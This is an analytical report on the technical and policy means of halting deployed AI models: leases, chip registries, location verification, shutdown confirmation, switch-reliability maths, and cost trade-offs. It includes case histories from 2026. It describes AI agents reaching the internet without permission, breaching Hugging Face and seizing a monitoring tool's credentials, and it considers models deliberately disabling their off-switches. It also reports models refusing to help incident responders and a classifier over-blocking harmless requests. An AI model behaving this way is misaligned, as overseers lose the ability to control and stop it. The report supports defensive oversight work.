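| Design | Cost in delay | Cost in sovereignty | Cost in resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few large sites | Distant users wait slightly longer | Many countries have no site of their own | Losing one site removes more capacity |
| Full inventory of replicas | Each replica must register before it starts | Customers must reveal where they run the model | A broken register can block new replicas |
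| Fail-closed leases | Little for ordinary requests | An outside authoriser can stop a country's sites | A long authoriser outage stops everything |
| Small models on devices, large ones in central sites | Harder requests have to travel | Data for harder requests leaves the device | Only the small model works offline |

Serving a model from fewer sites raises the chance that a shutdown order reaches all of them, and a large site can more easily afford staff who are always on duty. Users far from a site wait slightly longer. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a round trip to a site 10,000 kilometres away takes at least a tenth of a second. That delay hardly matters for an answer that takes several seconds to write, but it could matter for a robot or a spoken conversation.

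Spare capacity costs more when a model is served from fewer sites. If n equal sites share the work and one fails, each remaining site must do 1/(n − 1) more work. That is about 11% more with 10 sites and 50% more with three, so a developer with three sites would need many accelerators that are usually idle. A few large sites are also easier targets for an attacker and more exposed to a regional power failure.

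A full inventory of the model's replicas is easiest to keep if no site can run the model without a lease. The authoriser's records show which sites have permission, and each site can report its replicas when it asks to renew its lease. A site could report too few, so operators should compare its reports with other evidence. An air-gapped customer may refuse to share this information. Governments that want an independent list would need some way to track the chips.

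Leases raise the same sovereignty objection as chip licences. After the June order, Forrester's *Total Recall* warned clients about who could switch off a model and how little warning they might get. Customers who worry about this have a reason to choose an air-gapped system or an open model, so careless use of an off-switch could push them towards copies that are harder to stop.

Sharing the authority would answer part of this objection. Suppose the developer and the customer's government each run an authoriser. If both must renew a site's lease, either can stop the site, but so will an outage at either. If one renewal is enough, the service is more reliable, but it can be stopped only if both agree, which prevents one country from cutting it off alone but also makes it harder to stop. Requiring both renewals suits a model that could cause a disaster within hours, while requiring only one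 may be better for a model that hospitals rely on.

An air-gapped site could receive a 30-day lease each week on a storage device. To stop the model quickly, the customer would need its own trained staff and manual breakers. A developer that considers a month too long to wait for its most dangerous model to stop should keep that model off air-gapped sites.

The same reasoning supports putting small models on devices and keeping large ones in central sites. Nobody could reliably stop millions of phones within an hour, but this matters less if the model on them can do little harm. Small models are improving quickly, so the developer has to keep reviewing where to draw the line and can't assume that this year's model is safe to put on every phone because last year's was.

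### Released weights

A lease can't be enforced once a developer has published the weights, because anyone who downloads them can run them without a key, using software they choose. Any competent user could delete a countdown program included with the download.

Stop orders would also fail. Even if the developer could reach 10,000 holders of the weights and 99.9% of them obeyed, about ten would still have a copy, and any one of them could share it again.

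A developer that plans to publish a model could serve it under leases for several months first. If a serious fault appeared during that time, people could still stop every copy, provided nobody had stolen the weights.

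## Knowing where the chips are and confirming that they are off

Published or stolen weights still need accelerators to run, so finding a model outside its developer's control largely means finding the chips it could be running on. An operator can check its own inventory of replicas, but a government that has to act without the operator needs to know where the model could be running and, after ordering a shutdown, whether the model has stopped.

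*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists three capacities that governments might need: restricting training, restricting post-training (further training that adapts a finished model) and restricting inference. Stopping a deployed model means restricting inference. The paper grades 35 technical measures by readiness and finds that most plans for a halt rely on some that have no working prototype.

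In an appendix on emergencies, Barnett and colleagues consider it "relatively technically straightforward" to shut down a dangerous system that is confined to datacentres. That seems right if officials have found the datacentres and can also cut their backup power. If the system has spread to personal computers, Barnett and colleagues are unsure whether a shutdown is technically feasible at all. They suggest research into switching off parts of the electrical grid, electromagnetic weapons that disable electronics over a wide area, and cyberweapons. Any of these would harm many people who had nothing to do with the system, and a grid cut would leave laptops running on their batteries. Measures taken earlier, while the model still runs on chips that somebody can list, are more useful.

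### Registries and reports

A chip registry records who owns each accelerator and where it is. Scher and Thiergart describe a version in which owners register their chips with a central regulator and update the entry at every sale. They estimate that governments could set one up in less than a year, given strong political will. New chips are easier to record because few factories can make them. Ansari counts fewer than two dozen factories for advanced chips as of 2023, and compares a registry to the accounts that governments keep of nuclear material. A regulator would depend mainly on owners to declare chips already in use.

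Much of the research on registries concerns training. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), a developer could not easily evade a registry by splitting a training run across many small sites, because a split run needs more hardware in total. The developer could still add older, unregistered chips to the run. A registry gives less protection against unauthorised inference, since one replica needs few chips.

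Some proposals would require reports only from large clusters, which spares small owners the paperwork. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals with very different limits. One draft treaty would monitor clusters with as little computing power as 16 H100s. Two others would require licences from 10¹⁷ or 10¹⁸ operations per second (roughly 100 or 1,000 H100s). A limit of 1,000 H100s would cover most attempts to train a large model but could miss a building that runs several replicas of one.

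The regulator also has to check the entries. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes inspectors who compare the serial numbers of a random sample of chips with the records. If an owner has secretly moved 1,000 of its 100,000 chips, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. If the owner has moved only 16, the chance falls to about 5%, and inspectors would have to check roughly 17,000 chips to bring it back to 95%. Sampling would expose large-scale smuggling, but it could easily miss enough chips to run a copy of a model.

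A regulator could also ask an owner to send particular chips to a nearby US embassy within 24 to 48 hours, which is too little time to retrieve most chips from another country. Avellar and Grunewald expect little disruption, because datacentres already replace faulty chips. In one group of 1,056 GPUs, operators replaced about 0.45% a year.

### Checking a chip's location remotely

Satellite navigation is a poor way to locate an accelerator. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that GPS signals are too weak to get through a datacentre's walls and are easy to fake. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, favours measuring delays instead. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. At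 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, a round trip of t milliseconds means that the chip can be no farther away than

d = 200t / 2 = 100t kilometres

If a chip replies within 2 milliseconds, it is within 200 kilometres of the server. Using servers in several places can narrow the area further. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year, which is very little for this industry.

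An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its replies. If the regulator's estimates assume the slower routes of the ordinary internet, a private fibre line can make the chip seem closer than it is. An attacker who takes over one of the servers can falsify the timings, and an attacker who extracts the chip's secret key can have another chip answer in its place.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026) still considers these checks the best option when physical inspections back them up. It expects them to give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, but warns that their shortcomings have received too little attention.

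A shutdown needs more precise information than export control does. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports CSET's estimate that the location-verification method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That will often be enough to show which country a chip is in, but in northern Virginia it could leave officials with dozens of datacentres to search. The checks also work only when a chip is on and connected, so a chip that doesn't respond might be running a stolen model offline, or it might belong to an honest owner who still has it in a warehouse.

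NVIDIA announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require companies outside the US that specialise in renting out GPUs, known as "neoclouds", to use its location tool, Fleet Intelligence. The tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. NVIDIA gave no start date for the requirement. Voltgrid News reports that only NVIDIA's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips support the signed reports the tool relies on.

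The announcement weakens the claim that such tracking cannot work. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America, Congressman Bill Foster has since said that NVIDIA's representatives privately told him the company could implement the requirements.

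### Identifying cloud customers

A chip's location does not reveal which model it is running or for whom. Know-your-customer rules, which banks already follow, would require the cloud company that rents out the chip to verify the identity of the customer paying for it. Avellar and Grunewald also propose audits of how much computing each customer receives. Barnett and colleagues would extend identity checks to financial services and online job platforms, which would make it harder for a model acting on its own to earn money and rent machines.

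Export controls are already pushing companies to track who uses their chips. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) describes a US rule that took effect on 19 November. Overseas datacentres now need a licence to supply companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million points of processing performance. An H100 scores about 15,800 points, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Faisal also relays a report that NVIDIA now demands neoclouds' customer lists before it allocates chips.

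The rogue agent in the Brown University example worked through its owner's verified account, so identity checks would not have stopped it, but they could have helped officials connect it to the machines it was renting. A more careful customer could split a large job among several accounts so that each looked ordinary.

### Putting AI chips in a few monitored sites

Registries, inspections and customer checks become easier when the chips are in fewer places. Scher and Thiergart suggest moving AI chips into a small number of datacentres, with cameras and jointly monitored exits so that nobody can remove chips unnoticed. Companies and individuals could still own the chips and use them remotely. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that an operator could then cut power to every chip in a site from a single point. The draft treaty they base their analysis on would require owners to switch off any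 hardware whose use inspectors could not verify, and inspectors would keep checking that it stayed off.

Barnett and colleagues give this kind of centralisation a medium readiness rating, meaning that implementing it would take significant effort. Owners have already installed millions of chips elsewhere, and the new sites would need enough power and cooling for them.

Monitoring sites also works only for chips that owners declare. Avellar and Grunewald note that the International Atomic Energy Agency once relied heavily on inspecting individual facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. The agency now considers a wide range of information about a country's nuclear capabilities.

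### How many chips are unaccounted for

Researchers can trace most AI chips to a company but not to a building. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to their owners, but identified the facilities housing only about 3 million, or 15% of the total. The share is low partly because Epoch focused on large sites that it could verify from public sources. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further tracing to leave around a million chips unaccounted for. NVIDIA's location tool covers about 0.5% of the total.

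Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. The Center for AI Safety cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation, found in September that restricted NVIDIA chips were still reaching China through university purchases and Southeast Asia. Production records can also be misleading. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports an allegation that Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips.

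Gaps of this size matter more for inference than for training. Scher and Thiergart estimate that large training runs link thousands of chips, while dozens to a few hundred chips can serve a model efficiently. At 100 chips per copy, the chips smuggled in 2024 alone could run 1,400 copies of a model.

Searching for hidden datacentres also becomes harder as they get smaller. The table below uses Koopmanschap and Barten's figures.

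| Size of site | Power draw | Cooling | Can satellites pick it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | About 10 MW | Large water-cooled plant, unusual for so small a building | Usually |
| 1,000 H100s | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | With difficulty |
| 100 H100s | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units; the site fits in a 12-metre container | No |

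In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every datacentre above 10 MW but missed every smaller one in the sample. Small sites are also hard to find in electricity records, because millions of ordinary commercial customers use about as much power as 100 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

People can therefore probably find the accelerators running a commercial service with thousands of replicas, but they may well fail to find those running a single stolen copy.

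### Confirming that the machines are off

Once officials have found a site and ordered a shutdown, the simplest check is to measure its electricity use. They have to measure the backup supply as well as the grid feed. A meter shows a large drop clearly but is less reliable for confirming a complete stop. At 1 kilowatt per H100, a replica of a model running on 16 chips uses 16 kilowatts, less than 0.02% of the normal load of a 100 MW site.

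Scher and Thiergart suggest thermal imaging as another check from outside. A working datacentre tends to stay within a narrow temperature range all day, so a change suggests that the chips have stopped. However, a large building takes time to cool, and the heat from a few racks that are still running might not show.

Cameras inside the building can follow individual machines. Scher and Thiergart give the example of AI chips that plainly cannot be running because they are stacked on a table instead of installed in racks. However, somebody, or the model itself, could replace the video with a convincing fake. Avellar and Grunewald recommend cameras that prove their identity cryptographically, each in view of another camera. Inspectors watching remotely should also make unpredictable requests, such as asking staff to hold up a code.

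Inspectors on site can open racks and test equipment, but people may try to deceive them too. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors alleged that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro had conspired to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme involved showing inspectors fake servers with copied labels and serial numbers in place of the smuggled machines. Testing whether a server works would normally expose this trick. But after a shutdown, genuine servers would also be off, so fakes could pass for them while the real ones might be running elsewhere. Inspectors could therefore power up a random sample with the network disconnected, have each chip sign a fresh challenge, and switch the sample off again.

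Attestation alone cannot confirm that a chip is off, because a chip without power cannot sign a report. A missing report could also mean that somebody has disconnected the chip and is running the model offline. Attestation is more useful for checking that chips left on have loaded only approved software. Ansari notes that H100s already have counters for operations and power use. A future chip could perhaps use a similar counter to show how much it had computed since the stop order, if the count survived a power cut and nobody could alter it.

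Chip registries, physical locks and monitoring work better together. Inspectors could count the chips against the registry, padlock the circuit breakers in the off position, and leave cameras and power meters in place to detect a restart. The cameras and meters should report over a separate network that the model cannot reach. Even perfect checks at every known site would not rule out a copy of the model running at a site nobody had found.

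### AI and other computing in the same building

Scher and Thiergart advise against housing AI chips alongside ordinary servers, because cutting power to the building would stop both. Officials may hesitate to order the power cut, or may need time to find the right racks.

A mixed building also makes a shutdown harder to confirm. If a site contains only AI chips, almost any large power draw after a shutdown is suspicious. If it also has ordinary servers that use 10 MW, a 1% variation in their demand could hide 100 running H100s. A mixture of older and newer AI chips causes a similar problem, because inspectors can't easily predict how much power the site should use. Separate circuits would help here too if each had its own meter and inspectors checked that nobody had connected an AI rack to the wrong one.

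### Objections to tracking

Companies worry about what they would have to reveal. A location check discloses roughly where a chip is, but not the data it processes. Customer lists are more sensitive because a supplier or competitor could use them to learn who is expanding and how fast. CSET recommends that a certified third party run the servers for location checks, and a similar body could hold customer records. Confirming a shutdown requires less disclosure than confirming that a chip is doing permitted work, because inspectors can use meters and cameras without seeing the company's code or weights.

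Tracking could also concentrate power with whoever runs it. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their measures would significantly expand international governmental authority over AI development. They reply that controlling dangerous AI after deployment would require much more invasive measures and might be impossible. Readers who think such an emergency is unlikely will find this less persuasive.

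A registry by itself cannot turn anything off. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause that bars interpreting the bill as requiring a kill switch. But a government that knows where every chip is can more easily seize chips or threaten their owners. It would be safer to have one body keep the registry and another authorise shutdowns, with courts able to review both.

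A registry could also guide thieves and saboteurs, and a few large sites would be attractive targets. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) warns that American and Chinese companies already lease space in the same buildings, where a spy could walk in and plant a device. A registry would reveal little about the largest campuses, because Epoch AI can already find them from permits and satellite images. A few sites are also easier to guard than hundreds. The risk is greater for small sites that nobody would otherwise notice, so the registry should limit who can see their addresses.

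Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that the proposed tracking does not fit how companies actually build, deploy and move chips. Avellar and Grunewald accept that people can evade every method they describe, and that the US agency enforcing export controls has a small budget and outdated technology, but they argue that a check is still useful if it makes evasion more expensive. This argument supports export controls better than it supports a shutdown, which fails if one copy of the AI keeps running. Partial tracking would still shorten the search for the chips. Barnett and colleagues want international tracking to begin soon because delay will make it harder.

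## How reliable a shutdown is, and what it costs

A shutdown can fail even after staff have found the machines and given the order. A breaker may stick, an emergency password may have expired, or the program that halts replicas may crash. Staff can miss these faults because the off-switch isn't used in normal operation. Refineries and chemical plants have the same problem with their emergency shutdown systems, and their engineers have standard ways to calculate how often a switch will fail.

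### Hidden failures and testing

The probability of failure on demand is the chance that a safety device does not work at the moment someone calls on it. Suppose hidden failures occur at a rate of λ per year, and staff test the switch every T years and repair any fault they find. The chance that the switch is broken is close to zero just after a test and rises to about λT just before the next one. The average over the whole interval is therefore about

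λT / 2

This approximation works when λT is well below 1. A switch that breaks about once in ten years has a λ of 0.1 per year. If staff test it yearly, it will fail in about one in 20 emergencies. Monthly testing lowers that to about one in 240, because staff find faults sooner even though the switch breaks just as often.

IEC 61508, the main international standard for such systems, sorts them into bands by this probability. The switch would fall in the lowest band if tested yearly and one band higher if tested monthly. The rate of 0.1 is only an illustration, and a developer would have to estimate its own rate from test records.

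### Two switches with a shared weakness

Suppose there is a second switch, either switch can stop the model, and both are tested on the same day each year. If they fail independently, the chance that both are broken averages (λT)²/3, or about 0.003. This is slightly more than 0.05 squared because each switch is most likely to be broken just before the annual test, so the two risks peak at the same time.

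Two switches rarely fail independently. The same login service may control both, or one technician may have wired both relays wrongly. Engineers call a fault that disables several devices together a common cause, and write β for the share of failures that have one. If β is 10%, the probability of failure on demand becomes

((1 − β)λT)² / 3 + βλT / 2 = 0.0027 + 0.005, or about 0.008

Common causes produce a tenth of each switch's failures but nearly two-thirds of the chance that both switches fail together. Adding a third switch exposed to the same causes would lower the chance of total failure to about 0.005, and further switches would hardly lower it. Keeping two switches but reducing β, the share of failures from common causes, to 2% would lower it more, to about 0.004.

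Staff could get almost the same improvement by testing the two switches six months apart. They would still test each switch once a year, but every six months they would have a chance to find a fault that both switches share. This works only if staff who find a fault in one switch immediately check the other for it.

### Voting and spurious trips

Adding switches that can each stop the model alone makes missed stops less likely, but it increases the risk of spurious trips, which are shutdowns that happen when none was needed. Engineers manage this trade-off with voting. They install several channels, each able to signal for a stop, and choose how many must signal before the system shuts the model down. For an AI service, a channel could be an automatic monitor that watches agents for dangerous behaviour.

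The table assumes that each channel has a λ of 0.1, is tested yearly, and sends a false stop signal once every two years, which staff clear within a day. It also assumes that the channels share no causes of failure.

| What it takes to stop the model | Probability of failure on demand | Spurious trips |
|---|---|---|
| One channel, with no others | 0.05 | One every 2 years |
| Either of two channels | 0.003 | One a year |
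| Both of two channels | 0.1 | One every 700 years |
| Any two of three channels | 0.01 | One every 240 years |

Requiring two channels to agree before a shutdown prevents nearly all false stops but doubles the chance of missing a real emergency. Requiring any two of three channels to agree is better than using a single channel on both measures, and staff can take one channel out of service for testing while the other two keep monitoring.

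The figure of 240 years is too optimistic, because false signals have common causes too. If a tenth of them came from something that affects all three channels, such as a bad software update, the model would stop needlessly about once every 20 years. The probability of failure on demand would also rise, to about 0.013. Three monitors built on the same language model would probably share much more than a tenth of their failures.

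An ordinary business rule can also stop a service by accident. On 17 July 2026 some users could not select Anthropic's Fable 5 because the company's systems wrongly required them to have usage credits. Anthropic applied a fix 16 minutes after the incident began and closed the incident after 71 minutes, according to the status notice in Pingoru's *Anthropic incident* (2026).

### Shutdown drills

A test helps only with the faults it can reveal. Many teams would be tempted to send a stop command to a spare replica each month and leave the building's breakers alone. Suppose such a test can find a share c of the hidden faults, and staff test the whole route only every L years. The probability of failure on demand is then

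cλT / 2 + (1 − c)λL / 2

If the monthly test finds 80% of faults and the complete test takes place every five years, the result is about 0.053. That is slightly worse than one complete test a year with no monthly tests. Adding a complete yearly test to the monthly ones would lower it to about 0.013.

A complete drill begins with an alarm that the people on duty don't expect. They decide whether to shut down, then log in with the emergency accounts, halt the replicas and open a real breaker, while somebody times each step and checks the power meters. Other sites can carry the load during the drill, so users need not notice it. Since the sites often run the same software, a drill at one can reveal a software fault that affects them all, but each breaker needs its own test.

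Staff should then practise the restart, including getting permission for it. The drill should also cover the tools responders expect to use. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that American commercial models refused requests to help with the response, and that Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model instead. A team that plans to rely on an AI assistant in an emergency needs to know in advance whether it will refuse their requests.

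### Failures that a model chooses

The industrial formulas assume that failures happen by chance, as when a refinery's relief valve fails. A model that is out of control might deliberately disable its off-switch, even the day after the switch passed a test. The event that creates the need for a stop could therefore also prevent the stop.

One way to include this risk is to suppose that the model attacks the switch in a fraction q of emergencies and succeeds with probability a. The total chance of failure is then roughly

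λT / 2 + qa

If q is 0.1 and a is 0.5, the attacks add 0.05. Switching from yearly to monthly tests would then reduce the total from 0.10 to about 0.054, and testing more often would barely reduce it further. These values are guesses, and q may be much higher for the emergencies that worry people most. As with stop orders and leases, multiplying the failure rates of two switches is no longer valid. A hand-operated breaker that no software can reach reduces a to nearly zero, which no amount of testing can do for a remote switch.

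Agents can also attack the tools that raise the alarm. On 19 July 2026, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about agents in the company's research systems. Less than three hours later, agents had obtained that tool's credentials. OpenAI has since concluded that developers need several independent controls and should expect models to attack those controls.

The formulas are still useful for stuck relays, expired passwords and other ordinary faults, which would prevent a shutdown whether or not the model resisted.

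### What a stop costs

Stopping a model interrupts everyone who uses it. Long jobs may lose unsaved work, and organisations that depend on the model have to switch to something else or wait. A broad shutdown also affects people who never used the model, such as other tenants in the same building, and shutting down many large sites at once can disturb the power grid. Restarting takes time because servers have to load the weights again, and after an official order, the developer may need permission first.

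False alarms also do harm by changing how people respond. If real emergencies occur once in ten years and the monitor raises a false alarm every two years, only one alarm in six is real. Staff who have dealt with five false alarms may be slow to act on the next one, even if it is real.

Operators can compare the cost of a needless stop with the harm that delay might cause. Let C be the cost of a needless stop, p the probability that the danger is real, and H the harm the model would do while people waited for better evidence if the danger were real. A real danger means that they will have to stop the model eventually, so an early stop wastes C only when the alarm is false. They should stop at once if

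pH > (1 − p)C

or, in terms of p alone, if p is greater than C / (C + H).

Suppose a needless stop costs $2 million, a dangerous model does $5 million of harm an hour, and an investigation takes four hours. H is then $20 million, and operators should stop the model if they think there is more than a 9% chance that the danger is real. The next table shows how preparation changes this threshold.

| Preparation | C | H | Stop if p is above |
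|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2 million | $20 million | 9% |
| Rehearsed restart that halves the cost of the outage | $1 million | $20 million | 5% |
| Fallback model that avoids three-quarters of the cost | $0.5 million | $20 million | 2.4% |
| Investigation in one hour instead of four | $2 million | $5 million | 29% |

A fallback model and a rehearsed restart both make it reasonable to shut a system down on weaker evidence. Faster investigation makes it more reasonable to wait for stronger evidence, because the delay does less harm.

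Operators can also begin with a partial stop, such as blocking the agents' credentials. If this costs $0.2 million and prevents 80% of the harm, it is worth doing when p is above about 1.2%. A full stop would then cost another $1.8 million and prevent the remaining $4 million of harm, so it is worth doing only when p is above 31%. Without a partial stop, a developer has to either shut down more than necessary or wait too long.

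The cost of a stop also affects which voting arrangement is best. Suppose that a real emergency occurs once in ten years, a failed stop does $1 billion of harm, and a needless stop costs $2 million. With the independent channels in the earlier table, two-out-of-three voting has an expected cost of about $1 million a year. Letting either of two channels trigger a stop has an expected cost of about $2.3 million a year, mostly from needless stops. If a fallback model reduces the cost of a needless stop to $0.5 million, the expected cost of the two-channel system falls to about $0.8 million a year, and it becomes the better choice.

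Developers can use a similar method to choose how often to hold drills. The total cost is lowest when yearly spending on drills equals the expected yearly loss from hidden failures. With a single switch and the same assumptions about emergencies, the best interval between drills is about seven weeks if each drill costs $100,000 and about four weeks if each costs $25,000.

H is usually the hardest of these quantities to estimate. If it includes even a small chance of catastrophe, the rule can justify stopping on almost any alarm. Developers should therefore decide in advance which warning signs could indicate a catastrophe, since people under pressure may disagree for hours about which signs do.

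### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, such a disagreement preceded the government-ordered withdrawal of Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon told the administration on the night of 11 June. The next day, the government imposed export controls on both models by letter. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

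The often-repeated 90-minute deadline came before the written order. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source at Anthropic who said the government called the company at 1 p.m. Eastern and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down.

| Time on 12 June (Eastern) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Morning | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model |
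| 1:00 p.m. | The government telephones with a 90-minute deadline |
| 2:30 p.m. | The deadline passes |
| 5:21 p.m. | The written order arrives |
| Just before 10 p.m. | Willison's test script loses access to Fable 5 |

The stop took nearly nine hours from the telephone call. Much of the time before the written order seems to have been spent arguing about whether a stop was necessary. Anthropic has not said publicly when engineers began turning the models off, so outsiders can't tell how long the technical work took.

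The order covered only foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic. But the company could not sort its users by nationality, so everyone lost access to a model that Anthropic described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The news also took time to reach people who used the model through other companies. Netlify, a web-hosting company that relays requests to AI models, posted a notice about failing Fable 5 requests more than six hours after Willison's script lost access, according to Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026).

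Anthropic's other models stayed up and served as the fallback. GitHub told users of its coding assistant that they could still choose Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 or Haiku 4.5. The State of AI, a secondary source, reports that sessions in progress failed and new requests went to a weaker model. Cosmic, a content-management company, moved its customers' agents to Opus 4.8. According to Cosmic's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*, these agents stayed on Opus 4.8 after Fable 5 returned unless the customer switched them back. The fallback probably saved most routine work but would have been less useful for tasks that only the stronger models could do. The law firm Steptoe concluded that nothing critical should depend on a single tool or model.

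Restarting took much longer than stopping. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government let the company restore Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick publicly confirmed (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Loading the weights would have taken hours at most. The rest of the time went on negotiating, reviewing the evidence and training a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests.

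The new classifier is a partial stop. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests instead. It also flags harmless coding requests more often than before. Anthropic had already set its classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless so that they would miss fewer attacks.

Whether the withdrawal was needless is still in dispute. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same software flaws, and that every model it tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the report's one demonstration of an attack. If so, H was close to zero, because an attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had seen the Amazon report, told Axios that the government's response seemed out of line with the report's contents. An administration official countered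 that other models did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. Anthropic had a commercial interest in its conclusion. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so nobody outside can check the official estimate of the danger.

The cost is just as hard to establish. In its statements, Anthropic gives no figures for lost revenue or interrupted work, and does not say whether the replicas shut down or the accelerators were switched to other models.

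### OpenAI's agents in July 2026

Stopping OpenAI's agents would have caused far less disruption at the start, because they were running an internal test of cyber skills and no customer depended on them. OpenAI's August technical report shows how the company noticed the problem and how long it took to contain it.

| Date | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
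| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI investigates an outage that agents caused and takes the affected system offline |
| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the intruders |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool raises another alert, at 12:03 UTC |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to Hugging Face and blocks the test from running |
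| 23 July | Staff report that all work using the model family has stopped; OpenAI locks the weights |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and inference on the main model and those derived from it |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version of the model |

OpenAI blocked the test about a day after the alert on 19 July, but took ten days to shut down the last version it found. That version had received little traffic, which may be why staff missed it. A complete inventory of replicas would have helped, even inside a single company.

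Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced on 16 July that the company had detected the intrusion earlier that week, largely with its own AI tools. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts the intruders' last action at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after the security team had cut network access. Cutting access protected Hugging Face, but the agents remained active inside OpenAI's systems until at least 19 July.

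The longest delay came before anyone tried to stop the model. A shutdown succeeds only if people notice the danger, decide to act and the switch works. If people miss 20% of emergencies, wrongly decide to wait in 20% of the rest, and the switch fails 1% of the time, about 37% of emergencies go unstopped. A perfect switch would lower this only to 36%. On 27 June OpenAI's staff had noticed something and traced it to the right test, but they advised against stopping it. The technical report gives no reason for this. The leaders who handled the outage on 5 July did not know how significant the agents' messages were, although another team had seen some of them in May.

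OpenAI's new default is that staff who receive a severe alert should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false (*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). The company is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds. This default suits internal tests because pausing one does little harm, so operators should do it even on weak evidence. The same rule would be harder to apply to a public service that hospitals use.

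OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. With the 30-minute rule, that would have left plenty of time to prevent the breach. But the company improved the monitoring after studying this incident, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would detect a different incident.

Nobody outside OpenAI has published a check of the containment timeline. The independent review, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by the AI evaluator METR, focused on 7 to 13 July and did not cover OpenAI's investigation or repairs. METR also found that many agents' runs ended together early on 12 July, a week before the alert, but doesn't know why. OpenAI does not explain in its report what was still running between 23 July, when staff reported that all the work had stopped,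 and 25 July, when the company stopped training and inference.

Stopping late disrupted far more work than stopping early would have. Pausing a single test on 27 June would have delayed some measurements. By late August, OpenAI had paused training on its newest models and moved staff to security work, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also delayed Astra's release. Some of that delay came from separate concerns about Astra's abilities, and OpenAI has not published cost figures.

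## What operators promise and what proposed laws would require

Large developers publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities they test for and how they will respond if they find one. California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in 2026, requires the largest developers to publish such a framework. The frameworks include promises to stop, but most of these promises cover the decision to stop rather than the mechanisms for carrying it out.

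### Promises and evidence

Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, promised in Seoul in May 2024 not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below an agreed threshold. A company could keep this promise without being able to halt a model already running, although newspapers called the promise a kill switch.

The companies' own frameworks go somewhat further. Under the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it has since rewritten, Anthropic would replace a model with a less capable one if the company could not provide adequate safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 called for halting development of a model that reached the "critical" level until the company had specified suitable safeguards. Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025 to cover models that might interfere with people's ability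 to shut them down. xAI's August 2025 framework lists a temporary full shutdown among the steps the company could take if leaving a system running made a catastrophe more likely.

None of these four documents sets a time limit for halting every replica or gives the results of a drill. The public evidence of how long a halt takes comes from the emergencies of June and July 2026, when Anthropic took about nine hours to withdraw two models and OpenAI took ten days to stop the last version of one. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for severe alerts is more specific than any of the earlier promises. It limits how long people may take to decide, but the halt itself could still be slow.

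### Where the proposals stand

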